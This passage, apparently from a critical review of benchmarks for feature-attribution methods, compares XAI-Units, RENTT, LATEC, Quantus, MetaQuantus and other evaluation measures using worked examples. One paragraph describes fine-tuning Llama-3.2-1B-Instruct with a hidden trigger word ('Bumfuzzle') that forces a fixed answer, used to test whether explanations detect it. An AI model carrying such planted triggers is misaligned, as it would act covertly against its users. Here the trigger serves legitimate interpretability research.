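They blame KernelSHAP's errors on its linear surrogate, which they consider unsuitable for non-linear networks. That can't be the whole explanation, because with enough samples KernelSHAP's regression returns the exact Shapley values of any function, and Shapley sampling estimates the same values. The gap between 0.355 and 0.010 on AND must therefore be mostly approximation error.

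The reference scores for the pertinent negative unit have a flaw. The unit tests whether a method recognises that a value of 0 can matter, and Lee and colleagues write that a feature with such a value should ideally get a non-zero score. But their formula compares the input with a copy in which the feature is set to 0. If the feature is already 0, the two inputs are identical, so the reference score is 0.

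The most convincing result comes from a unit whose classifier has irrelevant features, which add the same amount to every raw class score before the softmax. These features can't affect any probability, so they should receive zero attribution whatever the baseline. Every method did this except DeepLIFT, whose error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used software library. DeepLIFT's designers recommend a normalisation step when explaining the raw scores, but Captum applied it to the probabilities instead. Explaining the raw scores with the normalisation reduced the error to zero.

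XAI-Units also contains a language model with known behaviour. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer with one fixed Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". In the version they optimised most strongly for this response, removing one token at a time assigned all of the positive importance to the trigger word. Shapley sampling assigned it 67 percent and Integrated Gradients only 4 percent. In a version that kept more of the original model's abilities, even the best method assigned it only 8 percent, so the strong result comes from a model that does little besides give the fixed answer when the trigger is present.

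XAI-Units shares three authors with CAFE, an earlier explanation method meant to reveal conflicts between features, but does not include it in these comparisons.

### Converting a trained network into a decision tree

Setting weights by hand works only for tiny networks with a simple purpose. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, start from a trained network instead. Their algorithm, RENTT, uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear wherever the same ReLUs stay on. Each level of the tree asks whether one neuron is on, and the answers lead to a leaf with a linear formula:

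f(x) = w·x + b

The weights w are the feature effects, and the products w ⊙ x are the feature contributions. The intercept b belongs to no feature.

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which scored an applicant's repayment record, becomes a tree with one split. The leaf for x < 1 contains f(x) = x, and the leaf for x ≥ 1 contains f(x) = 1. A record of 2 years falls in the second leaf, where the effect of x is 0, its contribution is 0 · 2 = 0, and the intercept is 1.

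Monke and colleagues call these scores the ground truth. But within a leaf, the weights are the gradient and the contributions are the gradient times the input. Both can be computed with one backward pass, without building the tree. The tree adds a list of the regions and the inputs that fall into each. The conversion is exact, but it does not show that a user who asks how much a repayment record added should accept 0 as the answer.

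The first experiment tested implementation invariance. Monke and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and BreakDown to each network and to its tree. BreakDown fixes the features one after another at their actual values and records how the average prediction changes. On regression tasks, BreakDown's scores for a network and its tree typically differed by less than 5 percent. On several classification tasks they differed by more than 200 percent, and the differences for LIME and SHAP reached similar levels.

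Monke and colleagues conclude that LIME, SHAP and BreakDown lack implementation invariance. But all three use only a model's outputs, so they give the same explanation for two models whose outputs always agree, apart from variation due to random sampling. A likelier cause of the differing explanations is that the trees are incomplete. To save memory, RENTT builds only the branches that the dataset reaches. All three methods create new inputs, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that a new input may need a branch that does not exist.

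A further experiment compared the methods' scores with those from RENTT. On a network trained to compute

y = 4x₀ + x₁ + 0.001x₂

RENTT recovered the weight of 4. SHAP and BreakDown agreed with each other almost perfectly but differed from RENTT, for the same reason as in the constant-shift test. RENTT multiplies the weight by the feature's value, while SHAP multiplies it by the value minus the feature's average. If x₀ is 0.2 and its average is 0.1, RENTT's score is 0.8 and SHAP's is 0.4. For the function |x|, the scores matched once the different intercepts were taken into account.

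The relative error between RENTT and the other local methods ranged from 153 to 549 percent across all the regression datasets, and from 1,696 to 10,379 percent on classification. These figures include the difference in intercepts because Monke and colleagues consider the intercept part of each explanation. A difference in units may contribute to the classification errors, since RENTT's weights describe the raw scores before the final softmax. If the other methods explained probabilities, their scores would be much smaller. The errors therefore measure how far the methods are from gradient times input. Monke and colleagues designed both RENTT and the comparison, and they concede that the comparison may favour the meaning of importance its designers prefer.

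RENTT is far more efficient than an earlier conversion algorithm, but its use is still limited. Most of the networks in these experiments had two hidden layers with eight and four neurons, and the largest had 64 and 32. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The first layer of VGG-16 alone has more than three million neurons. The theory covers convolutional and recurrent networks, but the software handles only fully connected ones. Activation functions such as the sigmoid have to be approximated with straight line segments, and each additional segment makes the full tree grow faster.

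### Interventions that leave no artefacts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the effect of an intervention on a trained network as the reference score. Their artificial data allows a feature to change without producing an input unlike the training data.

For images they turn the cartoon birds of FunnyBirds into black-and-white silhouettes. Without colour some species look the same, which reduces the 50 classes to 47. Deleting a wing leaves a valid silhouette, and the drop in the class score becomes the reference score of every pixel in the wing. For time series, they trace the outline of the silhouette and record its distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points. For tabular data they use three features with values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The intervention lowers one feature by one level:

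gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01)

The table shows the overlap between each explanation and the reference. The scores in each add up to 1, and the overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two scores for each feature, so a perfect match gives 1. RISE uses random masks, and LORE explains a prediction with rules. A dash means that the experiment did not include the method.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
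|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data follows from the definition. A change of 0.01 is so small that gⱼ is almost exactly 0.01 times the slope. The labels in this task depend on whether

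0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. Take this sum as the output, with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.2. Lowering x₁ by one level changes the output by 0.00006, because the sine is flat at its peak, while lowering x₃ changes it by 0.0019. By this standard x₃ is about 30 times as important as x₁. But setting x₁ to zero would cost 0.5, and setting x₃ to zero only 0.04. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count it as an advantage that their intervention needs no external baseline. It does need a comparison point, however, and they have placed that point right next to the input.

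The gradient lost its lead on silhouettes, where the intervention removes an entire part. The ranking there also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap but was best at separating relevant from irrelevant pixels, scoring 0.932 where 0.5 is chance, while the gradient scored 0.500. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of image segments, which separate the bird from the background even if the scores of the individual parts are wrong.

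KernelSHAP's very low overlap on time series is hard to interpret because the method treated every time point as a separate feature and used a small set of reference data. The intervention may introduce artefacts here too, since deleting a wing can change the length of the outline, which moves all later values to different positions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed, which keeps the distances comparable but does not prevent this shift, so part of the drop in the output may come from the shift.

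One member of the group, Guidotti, is also among the inventors of LORE, which came second on the tabular data.

### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, introduces a method and a benchmark for tabular data in the same paper. The method is gradient times input with a filter. It collects the gradients gᵢ of all n training examples in a matrix,

M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and keeps only the directions in which the gradients are large across the training set, those with at least 1 percent of the strongest direction's weight (eigenvalue). With M_K as the reduced matrix and x̄ as the training average, the score of feature j is

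eⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · (g M_K)ⱼ

The benchmark has three tasks with 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, five features determine the class through weighted sums. The sparse task replaces the sums with non-linear functions such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses products of six features. The other features are noise. The reference score is again slope times distance from the average, but Katakam calculates it from the formula that generated the data. The table gives the rank correlation with the reference scores and the share of importance that each method placed on noise features in the interaction task.

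| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Noise share, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

AGOP-IxG led on both measures in every task, and took at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP. Its lead comes from the filter and not from the shared formula alone, because gradient times input has the same form. Whether the filter makes the explanations more faithful depends on what the networks learned.

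Katakam's networks probably learned some of the noise. Katakam reports 100 percent accuracy on the training data, although the labels contain random errors, and about 84 or 85 percent on new data in the non-linear tasks. A network can fit random errors only by memorising details of individual examples, and the noise features provide many such details. A faithful explanation would then assign the noise features some importance. The benchmark penalises this because its reference scores are based on the ground truth of the data rather than on what the network learned. Katakam leaves out misclassified examples for a similar reason, but a network can also use noise features when it classifies an example correctly.

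The filter could also hide what is unusual about a single case. Suppose the training gradients nearly always point along the first of two features, and the second falls below the 1 percent threshold. If the gradient for one applicant is (1, 0.5), the filter changes it to a multiple of (1, 0), and an auditor would not learn that the network responded to the second feature for that applicant.

Katakam also ran ROAR, the test that removes features and retrains, on two real datasets. AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods on one and third on the other, though the differences were too small to matter. Katakam attributes this to ROAR's use of average rankings over the whole dataset, whereas AGOP-IxG aims to explain individual cases. One would also expect this result if AGOP-IxG's lead on the artificial tasks came from how the benchmark defines a correct score.

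### One network with four sets of correct scores

A single example shows how much depends on the definition. Let a credit score be

f(x) = min(x₁, 1) + ½x₂

where x₁ is the repayment record in years and x₂ is savings. The applicant has x = (2, 1), and the average savings are 0.5. The function and the input are fully known, but the definitions behind these benchmarks give different reference scores:

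| Definition used by | Reference score | Record | Savings | Method that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Drop in output when the feature becomes 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Occlusion, Integrated Gradients |
| Monke and colleagues | Slope times value | 0 | 0.5 | Gradient times input |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tabular data | Drop in output when the feature falls by 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | Gradient, after rescaling |
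| Katakam | Slope times distance from the average | 0 | 0.25 | Gradient times input, with the average as baseline |

The record is the more important feature under the definition in the top row and has no importance under the others. A benchmark based on the top row would mark gradient times input wrong, and one based on the second row would mark Integrated Gradients wrong. Building the network by hand does not avoid this circularity, because even a fully known function can be summarised with one number per feature in more than one way.

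Lee and colleagues defend their use of a baseline on the grounds that most explanation methods also use one. This makes the comparison fair among methods with the same baseline, but it does not determine the order in which to remove interacting features. Even within XAI-Units, the baseline for AND and OR depends on the output, with all features set to false if the output is true and to true if it is false.

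Some tests do not depend on these choices. A feature that can't affect the output has a score of zero under all four definitions, which is why the DeepLIFT error in Captum is beyond dispute. These tests can reveal when a method assigns importance to such a feature, but not whether it correctly divides importance among the features that do affect the output.

XAI-Units currently combines approximation error and differences in definition in one number. Comparing each method with an exact calculation of what it is meant to compute would separate them. For example, a network with ten features has only 1,024 combinations of present and absent features, so its exact Shapley values are easy to calculate. The distance between KernelSHAP's scores and these values would be approximation error, and the distance between these values and the benchmark's reference scores would be a difference in definition.

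## Benchmark suites whose measures disagree

Reference scores exist only for datasets and networks built for the purpose. A data scientist explaining her company's own model has none, so she may run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who use such methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

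### The disagreement problem

Nearly all of those interviewed thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, since LIME returns the weights of a linear model and SHAP divides up a probability. They compare which features come out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
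|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (+) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Debt (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Savings (+) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Age (+) |

The measures give anything from a quarter to perfect agreement:

| Measure | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 0.75 |
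| Rank agreement | Share that both contain at the same rank | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 0.25 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.8 |

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to four datasets. Two were tabular, COMPAS with risk scores for 4,937 criminal defendants (7 features) and German Credit with 1,000 loan applicants (20 features). The other two contained news texts and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the feature rankings from 10 of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated for several defendants. For a recurrent network that sorts news by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

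On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 over image regions, while that between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units, regions or pixels, matters. It may, but the two pairs also use different methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether the units or the methods explain the gap.

Some of the figures also need to be compared with chance. For COMPAS, the lists contained the top five of only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and two random ones have an average feature agreement of 0.71 but an average rank agreement of only 0.14. The higher feature agreement on this dataset is therefore partly due to overlap expected by chance.

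On the tabular data, the gradient always agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input always agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues traced this split to the difference between additive and multiplicative noise. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the two pairs correctly measure different things, and a better approximation would not remove it.

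In a separate online study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, each compared five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68 percent of responses, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 percent of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third concerned how well the explanation fit their intuition, and 23 percent concerned the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fit with intuition is a measure of plausibility, and the other two reasons would be the same for any network.

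Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule, such as using their favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The 86 percent that Krishna and colleagues report as having arbitrary or missing strategies is therefore 12 of these 14 participants.

### Four measures that need no correct explanation

Measuring fidelity requires a metric that works on any network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) propose four such metrics in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, and lower values are better on all four.

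The first is bias. It takes the set S of pixels that an explanation e scores highest (or lowest) and compares their scores with Shapley values s, estimated by random sampling:

bias = (1/|S|) · | Σ_{i in S} sᵢ/‖s‖ − Σ_{i in S} eᵢ/‖e‖ |

Summing over S before comparing makes the estimate much more precise for the same amount of computation, because sampling errors in single pixels average out. However, errors in the explanation average out too. If the Shapley values of three pixels are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the explanation gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), the bias over the top two is zero, even though the explanation ranks them in the wrong order.

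Bias also relies on a reference, since it treats the Shapley values as correct, so exact Shapley values would have zero bias by definition. Zhang and colleagues deny that this favours methods based on Shapley values, because LRP came out less biased than DeepSHAP. But DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values, and its result only indicates that the approximation is poor.

The second measure is meant to show how much of what the network computes an explanation leaves out. The tester masks the pixels with the smallest scores until they account for 5 percent of the map's total, fills them with the average pixel value, and measures how far the activations φ of the last convolutional layer move:

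unexplained part = α · ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

The constant α scales the scores so that 1 is the average distance between an image's activations and the mean over all images. On a small network (LeNet), LIME scored 0.54, the gradient 0.83 and gradient times input 0.98. On the ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all methods except LIME scored above 1, so masking supposedly unimportant pixels moved the activations further than that average distance. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy maps, which scatter the masked pixels over the whole image and destroy its context. This is a familiar weakness of removal tests. The 5 percent rule adds another weakness, because a map that gave every pixel the same score would have only 5 percent of its pixels masked, whereas the maps in the experiment had about 30 percent masked on average.

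For the third measure, robustness, the tester hides half of the image, computes a new map ê, and compares the scores in the visible half V:

non-robustness = (1/‖e‖) · √( Σ_{i in V} (eᵢ − êᵢ)² )

Guided Backpropagation had the lowest value on nine of ten networks, and LIME had the highest on all ten, between 1.2 and 6.8. A low value isn't always desirable. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), hiding x₂ correctly lowers the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ from ½ to 0, because x₁ has no effect without x₂. Guided Backpropagation's maps also barely changed in the weight randomisation test, so its stability here may come from the same insensitivity.

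The last measure, mutual verification, is the distance between the maps of two methods after scaling both to length 1:

distance = ‖ e₁/‖e₁‖ − e₂/‖e₂‖ ‖

LRP, gradient times input and DeepSHAP agreed closely, which Zhang and colleagues call convincing. But the three methods do nearly the same calculation, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation. The basic rule of LRP equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, and DeepSHAP is built on DeepLIFT, which Zhang and colleagues list as similar to LRP. Even methods that calculate differently can all be misleading, as four were about the signal in the two-variable model x₁ − x₂. Zhang and colleagues accept that methods can agree and all be unreliable.

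*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training objective, so that a developer can set how much the methods disagree. This training changes the network, and the explanations of the new network may well be accurate. But their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because the network was trained to produce it.

### Quantus, OpenXAI, VXAI and LATEC

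Because good measures are scarce, benchmark suites combine many measures. Quantus, a software library published by Hedström and colleagues in 2023, has 27 in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation (agreement with annotated regions), complexity (how few features a map uses), randomisation and axioms. OpenXAI, by Agarwal and colleagues (2022), has 11 measures of faithfulness and stability. Six of these are Krishna and colleagues' measures of agreement between two explanations, with the second explanation replaced by the weights of a logistic regression. This reference gives the gradient a perfect score and penalises every method that returns weights times input.

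*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), the review accompanying DFKI's VXAI catalogue of measures, sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 individual measures. The review classifies each group by the type of explanation, by how much context the measure needs, and by seven desirable properties, including fidelity, plausibility and continuity. The catalogue makes it easier to find a measure and to notice when two papers use the same idea under different names, but it doesn't settle which measure to believe when two conflict.

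*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark that examines how often the measures conflict. It applies 17 explanation methods to images, three-dimensional scans (volumes) and point clouds, with three datasets and three network architectures for each. It scores the resulting maps on 20 measures: 11 of faithfulness, six of robustness and three of complexity, for a total of 7,560 combinations. The table gives five methods' ranks among the 17 on images, according to seven of the faithfulness measures. LRP Attention is a version of LRP for transformers, and DeepLIFT SHAP is another name for DeepSHAP.

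| Measure | LRP Attention | LRP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 1 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| ROAD | 1 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Insertion | 4 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Deletion | 6 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Removal of image segments (IROF) | 16 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Sufficiency | 17 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 9 |

LRP Attention comes first for faithfulness on pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD. But sufficiency, which measures whether inputs with similar maps receive the same predicted class, places LRP first and LRP Attention last. Integrated Gradients comes 5th on insertion and 14th on deletion, although both tests use the same ranking of pixels, in opposite directions.

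Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks a method receives from different measures vary less than random ranks would. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), the ranks on images varied less than random in only about 27 percent of cases. The ranks in the other cases may not be random, because a test with as few as three measures in a category can easily miss real agreement. The measures mostly agreed on KernelSHAP, largely because it ranked near the bottom. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes the same disagreement between measures for classifiers of tabular data.

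Rankings were similar across datasets and architectures of the same kind, except for the Grad-CAM family and for LRP, which needs different rules on transformers. Rankings depended heavily on the type of input. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images (14.7 out of 17) and the best on point clouds (5.2 out of 14).

Klein and colleagues chose the explanation methods' parameters by looking at the maps, and found that the ranks of the top five methods were stable under other reasonable settings. The parameters of a measure can affect ranks more. In the ROAD experiments, changing the method for filling in removed pixels moved one variant of Integrated Gradients from worst to best.

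They propose handling conflicting measures by ranking the methods on every measure and reporting each method's average rank and the spread of its ranks. On this basis they recommend Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their own results for point clouds don't support this, since Expected Gradients has an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14 there, slightly below the middle.

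An average over measures also depends on which measures it includes. Several of the 11 faithfulness measures are variants of pixel removal, so the average favours methods that do well on those. On volumes, three of the measures produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, so the average counts that ranking three times. The ranking largely follows the order in which Klein and colleagues list the methods, as it would if the scores had been tied.

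Klein and colleagues themselves found that all three complexity measures are flawed because they treat pixels separately and ignore their positions. A compact Grad-CAM blob therefore counts as more complex than a few isolated pixels, although most people would find the blob easier to read.

### Robustness and the network's share of the blame

LATEC's six robustness measures conflict too. Integrated Gradients ranks first on images by two of them and between 11th and 13th by the other four. The two that favour it compare the map of an input x with the maps of nearby inputs x′:

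max-sensitivity = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖

local Lipschitz estimate = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Three of the others use relative changes and divide the change in the map by the change in the input, the output or the network's internal activations.

All of these measures attribute an unstable map to the explanation method, but the instability may lie in the network. Suppose a network computes the larger of two numbers, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), and compare the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) with a baseline of zero:

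| Method | Map for (1, 0.99) | Map for (0.99, 1) | Distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.014 |

On both measures, the first two methods are a hundred times less robust than the others. But all four maps are calculated correctly. The gradient jumps because the slope of the function jumps, so a gradient map that changed smoothly would be wrong.

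Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, published in December 2025, try to take the network out of the measurement. They object that existing tests call two inputs similar when they look alike or are numerically close, even if the network responds to them very differently. Their definition adds a condition on the output. An input x̃ is similar to x if

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

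where F is the raw score of the predicted class. The robustness of a method is then the average distance ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ over such inputs, and lower is better. They call it output similarity-based robustness (OSR).

Random noise rarely produces suitable inputs. In one example, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel led to a wrong class for about half of the images, and noise of up to 0.06 did so for 85 percent. Kiourti and colleagues therefore train a generative adversarial network for each image, in which one network generates pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from the original. They train it on about 1,500 copies of the image, with extra terms that keep the predicted class and control the raw score. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

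A test of whether OSR depends on how well the network is trained compared a good and a bad classifier on each of three datasets. Their accuracies were 99.1 and 69.0 percent on MNIST, 83.9 and 56.9 percent on CIFAR-10, and 94.5 and 76.5 percent on chest X-rays. The older sensitivity measure ranked the explanation methods differently for the good and bad networks. Integrated Gradients was the least robust method for the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth best for the bad one, and Guided Backpropagation fell from third to last on the X-rays. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

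Kiourti and colleagues wanted this consistency, but it could come from how they define OSR. It is an unscaled distance, so halving all of a method's scores would halve its OSR without changing the ranking of the features. Methods with small scores, or with maps that hardly depend on the input, would then do well on any network. The new condition also doesn't remove the original problem. In the example with max(x₁, x₂), both inputs give an output of exactly 1, so they count as similar however small δ is, and the gradient is still penalized for describing the function correctly.

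The condition is also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a high value, δ = 5, for the examples they show. With two classes, a drop of 5 in one raw score reduces a probability of 99.9 percent to 87 percent, which is a large change for two inputs that the network supposedly treats alike. The loss term that should enforce the limit is printed with its inequality reversed, so that it penalises gaps smaller than δ, though this may be a misprint.

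One of LATEC's relative measures already takes the output into account by dividing by the change in output, but Kiourti and colleagues did not compare OSR with that measure. They found that SmoothGrad, the second most robust method, had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and more faithful. If that holds more widely, choosing a method for its robustness could mean choosing a less faithful one.

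### Testing the measures themselves

When measures conflict, researchers can try to find out which ones work. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this meta-evaluation and provide software for it called MetaQuantus. It changes the input or the network's weights, then recomputes the explanations and their scores to see how the measure responds. It makes both small changes, which leave the predicted class the same, and disruptive changes, which alter it. For images, it adds noise of up to 0.001 per pixel as a small change and up to 1 as a disruptive one. For weights, it multiplies each by a random factor around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for a small change and 2 for a disruptive one.

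Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the response:

| | After a small change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Should be distributed as before (average p-value) | Should be distributed differently (1 − average p-value) |
| Ranking | Each explanation method should keep its rank | Each explanation should score worse than before |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the scores before and after. The average of the four numbers is the measure's overall result. Hedström and colleagues later used a score of this kind to compare versions of the weight randomisation test. In 2023 they tested two measures from each of five categories, with these averages on ImageNet:

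| Category | Better measure | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel flipping, 0.698 | Faithfulness correlation, 0.480 |
| Randomisation | Weight randomisation, 0.697 | Random logit (explains another class), 0.604 |
| Complexity | Sparseness, 0.636 | Complexity, 0.562 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate, 0.615 | Max-sensitivity, 0.610 |
| Localisation | Relevance mass (share inside the object), 0.580 | Pointing game, 0.537 |

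Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of their scores. After changes too small to affect the prediction, explanation methods kept their rank in only 33 to 34 percent of cases. The ImageNet experiment compared three methods, so a random ranking would have done as well. Faithfulness correlation is one of LATEC's 11 faithfulness measures, and Kiourti and colleagues used it for their finding about fidelity. Averaging over many images may cancel some of this noise, but this measure is a very unreliable way to rank methods for a single image.

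Hedström and colleagues note that no measure reached the ideal value of 1. Part of the shortfall comes from how they calculate this value. If a small change has no systematic effect on the scores, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.5. Of the 20 values reported for this criterion, 14 lie between 0.45 and 0.57, about what we would expect from a measure whose scores vary only randomly under small changes. Such a measure could reach at most about 0.88 overall.

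The criterion for disruptive changes is harder to defend. It requires scores to get worse when the weights are scrambled, but the explanation method is then explaining the scrambled network, and may do so well. On a linear model, gradient times input gives exactly what each feature adds to the output, whatever the weights are. A correct measure of faithfulness should give it the highest score both before and after scrambling, and MetaQuantus would rate that measure lower because its score didn't change.

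A good result also doesn't prove that a measure has anything to do with explanations. For example, a "measure" could ignore the map and simply return the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. Small changes would hardly affect this value, it would rank all methods equally every time, and it would usually fall after a disruption. It could therefore score close to 0.88, well above pixel flipping. Pixel flipping also depends on this probability, which may have helped its result.

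Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that, without correct explanations to compare against, nobody can determine whether a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture. MetaQuantus therefore tests only whether the measure behaves consistently. In measurement terms, it assesses reliability but not validity.
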